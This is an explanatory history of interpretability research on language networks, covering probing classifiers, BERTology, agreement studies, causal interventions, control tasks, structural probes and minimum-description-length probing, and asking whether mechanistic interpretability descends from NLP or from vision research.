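# Probing, BERTology and causal mediation analysis in the history of transformer interpretability

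## What were NLP researchers trying to find out about neural networks?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output. A network learns its numerical settings, called weights, from data. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up applying, so researchers have to work them out after training. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, focused studies of this kind date to as early as 2016, according to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Over the following years, NLP researchers trained small classifiers on networks' internal states (probing), catalogued what the parts of a widely used network named BERT encode (BERTology), and altered internal states to see how the output changed (causal mediation analysis, among other methods).

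From 2021, researchers who had studied the inner workings of image networks also studied those of language networks, calling this work mechanistic interpretability. Some NLP researchers have complained that it repeats their own work. Tracing how much of it came from NLP and how much from the work on images requires some familiarity with the networks themselves.

### Inside a language network

A language network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then recomputes these vectors in a series of steps called layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, calls each number in that vector a neuron.

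Most networks that NLP researchers studied in 2016 were recurrent. A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time and computes each hidden state $h_t$ from the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the current token. Information about the start of a sentence can reach later states only through this chain. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in memory.

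Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with recurrence and introduced the transformer. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, eight of them in the original design. From each token's hidden state a head computes three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying the hidden state with learned matrices. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

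$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. If the weight from *are* to *keys* is 0.9, nine tenths of the mix at *are* comes from the value vector of *keys*.

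Each part of a layer uses a residual connection to add its output to the hidden state, the vector it receives, rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) base their account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this. If we ignore a normalisation step that rescales the vector, the hidden state at any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and note that other researchers often call the vectors in it embeddings.

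An attention head reads from the residual stream at some positions and writes to it at another. Its queries and keys determine where it reads, while its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Vaswani and colleagues had described joining the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same answer. A researcher can therefore study a single head, or remove its contribution, without disturbing the other heads in its layer.

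### BERT and GPT

GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, predicts the next token from the tokens before it. A mask blocks all later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. BERT, which Google released later the same year, has no such mask, so each position can draw on the words on both sides of it. Ordinary next-word training would be useless for BERT, because the word to be predicted could leak into its own prediction through the other positions.

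Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to fill in gaps instead. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the network recover the originals. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a blank marker, replaced 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. They didn't use the marker for all of them because it would never appear when people later used the network.

In the sentence *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, BERT's hidden state for *keys* can contain information about the cabinet, but GPT's cannot, because it can't draw on later words. A finding about where BERT stores grammatical information may therefore not apply to GPT. This matters for the question of descent because the NLP studies mainly examined BERT, while Elhage and colleagues worked on GPT-type networks.

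The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, hidden states of 768 numbers, and 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues chose this size to match GPT, and the two architectures were nearly identical apart from the attention mask. BERT nevertheless averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against GPT's 75.1. Mueller and colleagues trace the demand for probing studies to the lack of an explanation for how networks achieved scores like these.

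### Keys, cabinets and verbs

Before either network existed, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg asked in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) what a network learns about sentence structure when it receives text as a plain string of words. They tested subject-verb agreement in English. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is plural because of *keys*, although *cabinet* is closer to it. Linguists call an intervening noun like *cabinet*, whose number differs from the subject's, an attractor. A rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor. To get these cases right in general, a network must do something equivalent to identifying the subject.

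The researchers collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, cut each sentence just before a present-tense verb, and trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They used 9% of the examples for training and kept 90% for testing, so that rare constructions would appear often enough to measure. The network received each word as an arbitrary symbol, without its letters, so it could not rely on a plural *-s*.

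The network made the wrong prediction in 0.83% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. A comparison network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, erred in just 4.2%, because the subject of most English sentences is close to its verb and a crude rule is enough. Sentences with attractors are a better test. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors it reached 17.6%, still far better than the noun-only networks, which erred in up to 84% of those cases.

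All these figures come from a network trained on the same distinction it was tested on. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb, such as *write* and *writes*. This network was wrong in 6.78% of all cases and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A Google language model with about a billion parameters was still wrong in 28.5% of sampled sentences with a single attractor. The researchers concluded that word prediction alone was not enough for learning such dependencies.

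Less than two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues contradicted that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained recurrent networks on next-word prediction in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, and found that the networks reliably predicted long-distance agreement. The test included nonsense sentences such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where meaning offers no help. In Italian, the networks did not lag much behind human speakers. According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), the study suggests that word prediction can teach a network a lot about agreement and the underlying notion of a syntactic subject.

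Both experiments measure behaviour by giving the network the beginning of a sentence and recording which verb form it prefers. Networks with the same error rate may work quite differently inside. One could hold the subject's number in a single neuron until the verb arrives, another could spread it over all fifty neurons, and a third could rely on surface cues that usually coincide with the subject.

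In sentences with one attractor, Linzen and colleagues found an error rate of 3.2% when no relative clause intervened, 9.9% when one did and began with a word like *that*, and 25% when the relative clause had no such word, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are*. The network evidently relied on function words, but error rates can't show where it stored information about grammatical number or which step updated it.

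### Correlational and causal evidence

Linzen and colleagues also briefly examined the network's hidden units. They fed the network 80 constructed sentence openings of two types, *The toys of the boy* and *The toys that the boy*, and plotted each unit's activation word by word. The number of the next verb is determined by *toys* in the first type and by *boy* in the second. Unit 1 tracked the number of *toys* throughout *of the boy*, but it reset at the word *that* and then tracked the number of *boy*. Unit 46 tracked the number of the main subject in both types, and Unit 27 tracked the number of the most recent noun.

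These plots are correlational evidence. They show that a neuron's activation varies with a grammatical property, but not whether the output depends on that neuron. In *The toys of the boy*, Units 1 and 46 both carry the number of *toys*, and the plots would look the same whether the prediction depended on either unit, both, or some other combination of units. Attention weights have the same limitation. Vaswani and colleagues had already noticed, from inspecting examples, that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of a sentence, but where a head attends does not show what the network does with the result.

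Causal evidence requires an intervention, a change to an activation while the network is running. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence: an event E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Applied to a network, the procedure is to run it on an input $x$ and record some measure $m$ of the output, say the probability of *are* minus the probability of *is*. The researcher then repeats the run on the same input, but forces one internal component $z$ away from its natural value $z_1$ to another value $z_2$. The effect is the difference

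$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. For Unit 46 one could take a sentence with a plural subject, set the unit to the value it has after a singular subject, and see whether the preference moves from *are* towards *is*. Linzen and colleagues did not go that far.

The result of an intervention can depend on the replacement value $z_2$, which may be zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from a different sentence. An effect close to zero also does not prove that a unit is unused, since another unit may carry the same information and compensate. Even so, causal evidence is central to what people mean by a mechanism. Under the strictest definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, research is mechanistic only if it finds causal steps at the level of internal representations, which excludes behavioural tests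 and correlations.

### How to tell whether one line of work descends from another

The other candidate ancestor began with research on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened a series of articles in the online journal Distill that reverse-engineered InceptionV1, an image classifier. It made three claims, which it presented as speculative: networks consist of understandable features, such as curve detectors; weights connect these features into circuits that can be read as algorithms; and similar features and circuits recur in different networks.

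The claim that a method for studying transformers came from NLP, or from this work on vision, can be tested by priority, acknowledgement and people. The proposed source must have come first. The later work may cite or otherwise credit it, and the same researchers may have worked on both. These tests sometimes support different origins for the same paper. Elhage and colleagues state that their work follows earlier papers on attention heads, and they refer readers to the BERTology literature, but one of them, Chris Olah, is also the first author of *Zoom In*.

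A method must predate another to have influenced it, but coming first proves little by itself, because people sometimes invent the same thing twice. Saphra and Wiegreffe report public complaints from NLP researchers that newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. If those complaints are accurate, they are evidence against influence, because someone who reinvents a tool did not get it from its first inventor. Two groups may also draw on a common older source. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first mechanistic interpretability study was arguably the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm for neural networks, because it examined every weight and activation of a small network to see what the network had learned.

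A paper may cite earlier work only as a courtesy, added after the research was finished, or fail to cite work it drew on. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the method to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. A reader of that guide could adopt the method without learning who had used it first. A shared author is stronger evidence of contact between the two lines of work, but it does not show whether aims or methods carried over, since a researcher can take an aim from one field and methods from another.

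## What is a probing classifier, and where did the idea come from?

Linzen and colleagues looked for grammatical number by plotting the activations of single units and inspecting the graphs by eye. That is manageable for 50 units, but BERT has 768 numbers per token at each of 12 layers, and a plot of one unit misses any information that the network spreads over many. A probing classifier, or probe, automates the search. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from a network's hidden states. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about that property.

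### The procedure step by step

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the set-up with two functions. The network under study, $f$, turns an input $x$ into a prediction and on the way produces a hidden state $f_l(x)$ at each layer $l$. The probe, $g$, turns $f_l(x)$ into a guess about some property $z$. To find out whether BERT's hidden states contain the grammatical number of nouns, a researcher would proceed as follows:

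1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in the later steps changes its weights.
2. Run it on a collection of sentences and save the hidden state of every noun at every layer.
3. Label each saved hidden state as singular or plural. The labels can come from human annotators or from an automatic tagger.
4. For each layer, train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone, without access to the text.
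5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on sentences that played no part in its training.
6. Compare the accuracies across layers and against baselines.

The simplest common choice for step 4 is a linear probe:

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and $b$ contains one number per class. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. With two classes and the 768 numbers in BERT's hidden state, the probe has 1,538 adjustable values, compared with 110 million in BERT itself. Geometrically, training fits a flat boundary in 768-dimensional space to separate singular nouns from plural nouns.

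A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 85% of the nouns in the test set are singular, a classifier that always answers "singular" scores 85%, so a probe that reaches 87.8% is only 2.8 points better. Researchers therefore report this majority baseline, and often the accuracy of the same probe on simpler vectors or on a copy of the network with random weights. Some add an upper bound, such as human performance. Later critics proposed stricter comparisons, such as control tasks with random labels.

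### The first studies, on word vectors

According to Belinkov, the earliest work of this kind was two papers that appeared at the same conference in Lisbon in 2015. Both examined word vectors, also called word embeddings. An algorithm computes a word's vector from the contexts in which the word occurs in a large body of text, and the word has the same vector in every sentence.

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, wanted a better way to compare the algorithms that produce word embeddings. He trained linear classifiers on the vector of a single word to predict seven properties: its part of speech, gender, case, number and tense, its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and that word's part of speech. The data covered Basque, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish. With 200-dimensional vectors, four of the algorithms averaged between 80% and 82% across the tasks,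 while a fifth, GloVe, stayed near 70%.

No classifier that is given one fixed vector per word can be right every time, because a form like *put* may be present or past. Köhn estimated the highest possible accuracy by assigning each word its most frequent class, and classifiers using the better vectors came close to it on all tasks. He also proved that a linear classifier of this type assigns each class a single convex region of the vector space. High accuracy therefore means that nouns, for example, occupy one connected region rather than many scattered ones.

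In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) looked for facts about the world in vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They trained logistic regression, a close relative of the linear probe, to predict entries in the FreeBase database from these vectors. They tested the model on countries missing from its training data, for which it had to predict every attribute. For yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank, its accuracy was 0.90, compared with a majority baseline of 0.86 and an upper bound of 0.96. For numerical attributes, the researchers measured how far each prediction put a country from its true place in a ranking. The error averaged 22% of the ranking's length, compared with 35% for a baseline that always predicted the mean.

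The probe did worse than the baseline on the countries' numeric ISO codes, which follow a roughly alphabetical order that has nothing to do with how people write about the countries. It predicted telephone calling codes well, but those follow geography, with codes beginning with 2 being African, for example. The vectors need not contain the calling codes themselves, because a probe can predict one property from another that correlates with it.

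### From word vectors to hidden states

From 2016, researchers applied the same method to hidden states, which are vectors a network computes while processing an input, rather than to finished word vectors. Shi, Padhi and Knight studied recurrent networks that translate text. In these networks, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors and a decoder produces the translation from them. Older translation systems had used explicit grammatical rules or phrase tables, and Shi and colleagues wanted to know how much syntax the new ones learned without them. According to Belinkov, they classified the network's hidden states into grammatical categories. Their tasks included predicting the tense of the main verb and the sequence of the largest phrases in a sentence.

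Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, extended this to word structure in languages with many more word forms than English. They trained LSTM translation networks on transcripts of TED talks, froze the encoder, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech. A linear probe gave lower accuracies but similar trends. For Arabic-to-English translation, the classifier's accuracy on hand-labelled data was 80.3% when the network received whole words and 93.7% when the network built its word vectors from letters. The improvement was largest for words that had not occurred in training.

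The comparison between layers had the most lasting influence. In two-layer encoders, probes predicted parts of speech better from layer 1's hidden states than from either the input word vectors or layer 2's hidden states, even though the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher layers mainly represent meaning. Their probes tested only word structure, so the claim about meaning was a conjecture.

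They also trained a network to copy Arabic sentences instead of translating them. It copied them almost perfectly, but a probe predicted parts of speech less accurately from its hidden states than from those of the translation networks. A network can therefore produce better output without its vectors containing more grammatical information.

### Whole sentences in one vector

Many systems of the period compressed a sentence into a single vector. Developers usually compared these vectors by using them in applications such as sentiment classification, which shows which vectors are more useful but not why. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) instead tested the vectors for three simple properties of the sentence: its length, whether it contains a given word, and which of two given words comes first.

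They drew 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia, used 150,000 of them to train the classifiers, and compared two main ways of making a sentence vector: averaging the word vectors, and taking the final state of an LSTM trained to reproduce its input sentence. Classifiers given LSTM vectors with enough dimensions identified which of eight length ranges a sentence fell into with 82% to 87% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 20%. With vectors from the largest LSTM, accuracy on word order reached 91%, against 50% for guessing.

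Classifiers could predict sentence length from the averaged word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, although averaging would seem to remove that information. Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy hardly fell, so the information did not come from particular words that are typical of long sentences. They traced it to the magnitude of the averaged vectors. Word vectors point in many directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged, and more so in longer sentences. If $n$ word vectors were independent and centred on zero, the typical magnitude of their average would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

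Averaged vectors also gave about 70% accuracy on word order, which is even more surprising, because *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* have the same average. As a control, the researchers repeated the test without the sentence vector, giving the classifier only the two words, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The classifier was therefore relying almost entirely on what it had learned during its own training about which words usually come first in English. Accuracy with the LSTM's vectors fell sharply in the same test, which is good evidence that those vectors did encode word order.

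*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) turned the approach into a standard test set of ten "probing tasks". The researchers built the tasks from sentences in a corpus of books, with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences for each, and applied them to three kinds of encoder trained in eight ways. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only which words occur in the sentence, and the researchers' estimate of the highest accuracy one could reasonably expect.

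| Task | What the classifier predicts | Words only | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length ranges | 22.7 | 100 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 chosen words occurs | 97.8 | 100 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 49.5 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | How deeply phrases nest | 24.1 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | The sequence of the largest phrases | 41.9 | 84.0 |
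| Tense | Tense of the main verb | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Singular or plural object | 64.0 | 86.5 |
| Odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 38.0 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 50.5 | 85.0 |

The tense result shows how easily a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Conneau and colleagues used different target verb forms for training and testing, so memorising verbs did not help. A classifier that ignored sentence structure still came within eight points of the upper bound, because the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense. The main verb's tense was the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, and the subject's grammatical number was the most common number in 75.9%. The same regularities let Linzen and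 colleagues' noun-only network do well on easy sentences. Averaged word vectors also did well on tense and number, but no better than chance on bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion.

### Testing a hypothesis about an algorithm

All these studies looked for linguistic properties. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) instead used probes to find out which procedure a network follows. They trained small recurrent networks with 15 hidden units each to read arithmetic expressions such as *( ten minus ( five plus three ) )* one symbol at a time and give the result.

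There are at least two ways to do this. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. It stores the ten, adds five and three to get eight, and subtracts the eight when the bracket closes. A cumulative strategy keeps a running answer to the whole expression, which goes from ten to five to two. It doesn't need to store earlier results, but like the recursive strategy it has to remember the operators before the open brackets to know whether to add or subtract the next number. Just after the word *three*, a network using the recursive strategy should have 8 in its hidden state, and one using the cumulative strategy should have 2.

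Hupkes and colleagues derived such predictions for every step and trained "diagnostic classifiers" to test them against the hidden states. The states fitted the cumulative strategy better. That strategy also explains why the networks' accuracy declined only mildly on expressions longer than any in their training data. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the running total to see whether the answer changed with it. But Hupkes and colleagues were studying an algorithm, which brings their work closer to the later aims of mechanistic interpretability than cataloguing grammatical properties would.

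### Probes for image networks

In October 2016, two months after Adi and colleagues posted their paper, Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* proposed a technically identical tool for image classifiers. The formula for the linear probe above is theirs. They compared probes to thermometers that take measurements at many points in a network without affecting it.

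The NLP studies mostly looked for properties that the network had never received as labels, such as parts of speech in a translation network, whereas Alain and Bengio trained each probe to predict the same classes as the network itself, though they noted that other labels would work too. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 87% after the fourth of the sixteen blocks they measured, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the last, rarely rising from one block to the next.

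Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, because each layer works only with what the previous layer passes on. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. A linear probe can still do better on later layers because they hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw bytes. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph. The same reasoning applies to text. When a linear probe does better at layer 5 of a language network than at layer 2, the network has made the property easier to extract but hasn't necessarily computed anything new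 about the sentence.

They also used probes to find faults. They built a deliberately oversized network of 128 layers with a shortcut around the first half. It trained successfully, but they found with probes that the bypassed layers contributed nothing. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on untrained layers with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%. Because random layers can help a probe this much, Conneau and colleagues included untrained encoders in their comparison.

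### Two origins

The two lines of work share no authors, and their citations suggest that they began independently. The revised version of Alain and Bengio's paper cites work from 2017, including a study that explains the predictions of recurrent networks on text, but none of the NLP probing studies. The closest predecessor they name is a 2011 analysis of image networks by Montavon and colleagues. Adi and colleagues do not cite Alain and Bengio, whose paper came out after the first version of theirs. Belinkov and colleagues do not cite it in 2017 either, though it had been public for months by then.

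The two fields were nonetheless in contact. Belinkov and colleagues built their translation networks with an attention mechanism that Bengio had helped to invent, and they cited him for it. But nothing in these papers indicates that either field took probing from the other, and Belinkov wrote in 2021 that the idea had been "concurrently proposed" for vision.

Probing had no single inventor in NLP either. Adi and colleagues cite neither Köhn nor Gupta and colleagues, although both papers were a year old. They describe their method as complementary to earlier studies that inspected hidden units. But later NLP studies soon cited earlier ones. Belinkov and colleagues credit Köhn, Shi and Adi, and Conneau and colleagues credit Shi and Adi with the general approach. The studies also shared authors. Belinkov co-wrote the paper by Adi and colleagues, and Marco Baroni worked on both the FreeBase study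 and the ten tasks. Judging by these citations and shared authors, probing in NLP was a continuous line of research within two or three years.

The two lines of work later merged. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023), an NLP paper, cites both Adi and Alain. *LPASS* (2025), which applies the method to language models that look for security flaws in code, uses Alain and Bengio's term "linear classifier probes". A researcher who trains a linear probe on a transformer today may therefore have taken the name from work on images and the practice of testing for linguistic properties from NLP. The Distill project on InceptionV1 began only in 2020, too late to be the source of either.

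### The structural probe

Probing for a single label, such as plural, leaves out most of what linguists mean by syntax. They describe the structure of a sentence as a parse tree, in which every word except one depends on another. In one common way of drawing the tree for *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, *keys* depends directly on *are*, while *cabinet* depends on *to*, which depends on *keys*. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. *Keys* is one link from *are*, despite the three words in between, and *cabinet*, right next to the verb, is three links away.

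Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states reproduce these distances. Their probe is a matrix $B$, which maps each hidden state linearly into another space. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ in that space is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training on sentences with known parse trees adjusts $B$ so that $d_B(h_i, h_j)^2$ comes as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree, across all pairs of words in a sentence. The network stays frozen, and the same $B$ applies to every sentence. A second probe of the same kind matches the squared length of the vector, $\lVert B h_i \rVert^2$, to the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the top of the tree.

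The distances are squared because squared distances can match the number of links between words in any tree, given enough dimensions. The top word goes at the origin, and each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. *Keys* is then one step from *are*, and *cabinet* is three. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from *are* to *cabinet* is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, the number of links. Ordinary distances cannot match every tree. If three words all depend on a fourth, each must be 1 away from it and 2 away from the other two. Two of them can lie on opposite sides of the fourth word, but that leaves no place for the third.

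To get a tree from the trained probe, one computes the distances between all the words of a new sentence and links the closest pairs first, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words form one tree. The depths then indicate which of two linked words depends on the other. According to Hewitt's own account of the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, for many sentences the links come close to the tree a human annotator would draw.

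Hewitt and Manning found suitable maps for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language network built from LSTMs, but not for the baseline representations they tried. The baselines matter because the map $B$ is trained on parse trees, so the probe could have supplied the syntax itself and taken only the words from the network. If it had, the same training should have produced similar trees from the baselines.

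## Does a successful probe show that the model represents the property?

A high probe score is ambiguous because the probe is itself a classifier, often trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. The network may have separated nouns from verbs in its hidden states, or the probe may have learned to tell them apart and used the hidden states only to recognise the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if hidden states preserve everything about a sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

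### Probes on untrained networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman investigated why probes do well even on untrained networks. They trained LSTMs on four tasks, including translation and next-word prediction, and compared them with untrained LSTMs with random weights. A probe with 1,000 hidden units used each word's hidden state to predict the word's part of speech (one of 45 tags) or its supertag (one of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours).

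The table gives percentage accuracies for first-layer hidden states. The trained network is a bidirectional language model, which combines an LSTM that processes text forwards with one that processes it backwards. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data, without using the network.

| Task | Share of labelled data used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
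|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, an untrained network scored within three points of the trained one on part-of-speech tagging. Random weights still mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and the mixture preserves much of the information about which words it came from. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe recognised combinations of words and memorised their tags, which takes many examples. That would explain why the untrained network fell below the baseline when the probe had only 1% of the data.

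They tested this by training classifiers to identify a word from the hidden state some positions away. The classifiers were more accurate with hidden states from the untrained LSTMs than with those from any trained one. The trained networks' advantage on grammatical tags therefore can't come from storing neighbouring words more faithfully, and is good evidence that they had learned some syntax.

Results from untrained networks also cast doubt on what Belinkov and colleagues concluded when they found that the first layer predicted parts of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same difference in untrained LSTMs, so it may be due to the architecture rather than to anything the network learned.

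### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. In their control task for parts of speech, every distinct word form receives one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. *Cat* might count as a preposition throughout. These labels have no grammatical content, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and recalling its arbitrary tag. For words that did not occur in training, it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

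$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

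Out of 1,000 test words, the linear probe tags 972 correctly and the probe with 1,000 hidden units tags 973. With random tags, however, the linear probe gets 712 words right and the larger one 928. The larger probe can do almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones, so its 973 correct answers are weak evidence that ELMo separates parts of speech. This is unsurprising given its size. ELMo's hidden states contain 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 adjustable values and the larger probe has more than a million.

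The control task measures how easily a probe can memorise, and a probe that memorises easily provides weaker evidence that the model represents the property. Selectivity does not measure how many words a probe tagged by using grammar. Giving each word its most frequent tag is right about 90% of the time, so both probes must have used some information about context to reach 97%. The control task can't show whether that information was grammatical or merely the identity of the neighbouring words.

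Many researchers had tried to limit what their probes could learn by using dropout, which switches off random units during training. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. But a more complex probe did better at finding the word on which another word depends. A probe with two hidden layers scored 92.8% on this task even after tuning for selectivity, while a simpler bilinear probe scored 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax trees.

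Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A probe with one hidden layer predicted parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1% from an untrained version of the network, but its selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on the untrained network. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's explanation for the difference in selectivity is that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must rely more on what the network has learned.

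Control tasks suit properties of single words, as Belinkov notes, but it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, since sentences rarely recur. Control tasks also assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, which is disputable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a language model through a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite.

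### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Zhang and Bowman had to cut the probe's training data to 1% before it scored worse on the untrained network than on the trained one, and Hewitt and Liang had to choose the probe's size by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that needs no such tuning: the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

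Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. With a good probe, Alice can send the labels in few bits, because a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.07 bits at 0.95. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on these. She uses it to encode the next block of labels, after which they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ classes and $S$ blocks that end at labels $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

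$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the hidden states, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

As a small invented case, take eight nouns to label as singular or plural, in blocks that end at the second, fourth and eighth noun. The first two labels cost one bit each. Network A separates the two classes clearly, so a probe trained on two examples gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two nouns, and after four examples it gives 0.95 for each of the last four:

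$$L_A = 2 + 2(0.322) + 4(0.074) \approx 2.9 \text{ bits}$$

With network B, the probe is still guessing after two examples and reaches 0.8 after four:

$$L_B = 2 + 2(1) + 4(0.322) \approx 5.3 \text{ bits}$$

After training on all eight nouns, both probes might reach the same accuracy on new ones, so the networks would score the same in an ordinary probing study. The code for B is longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

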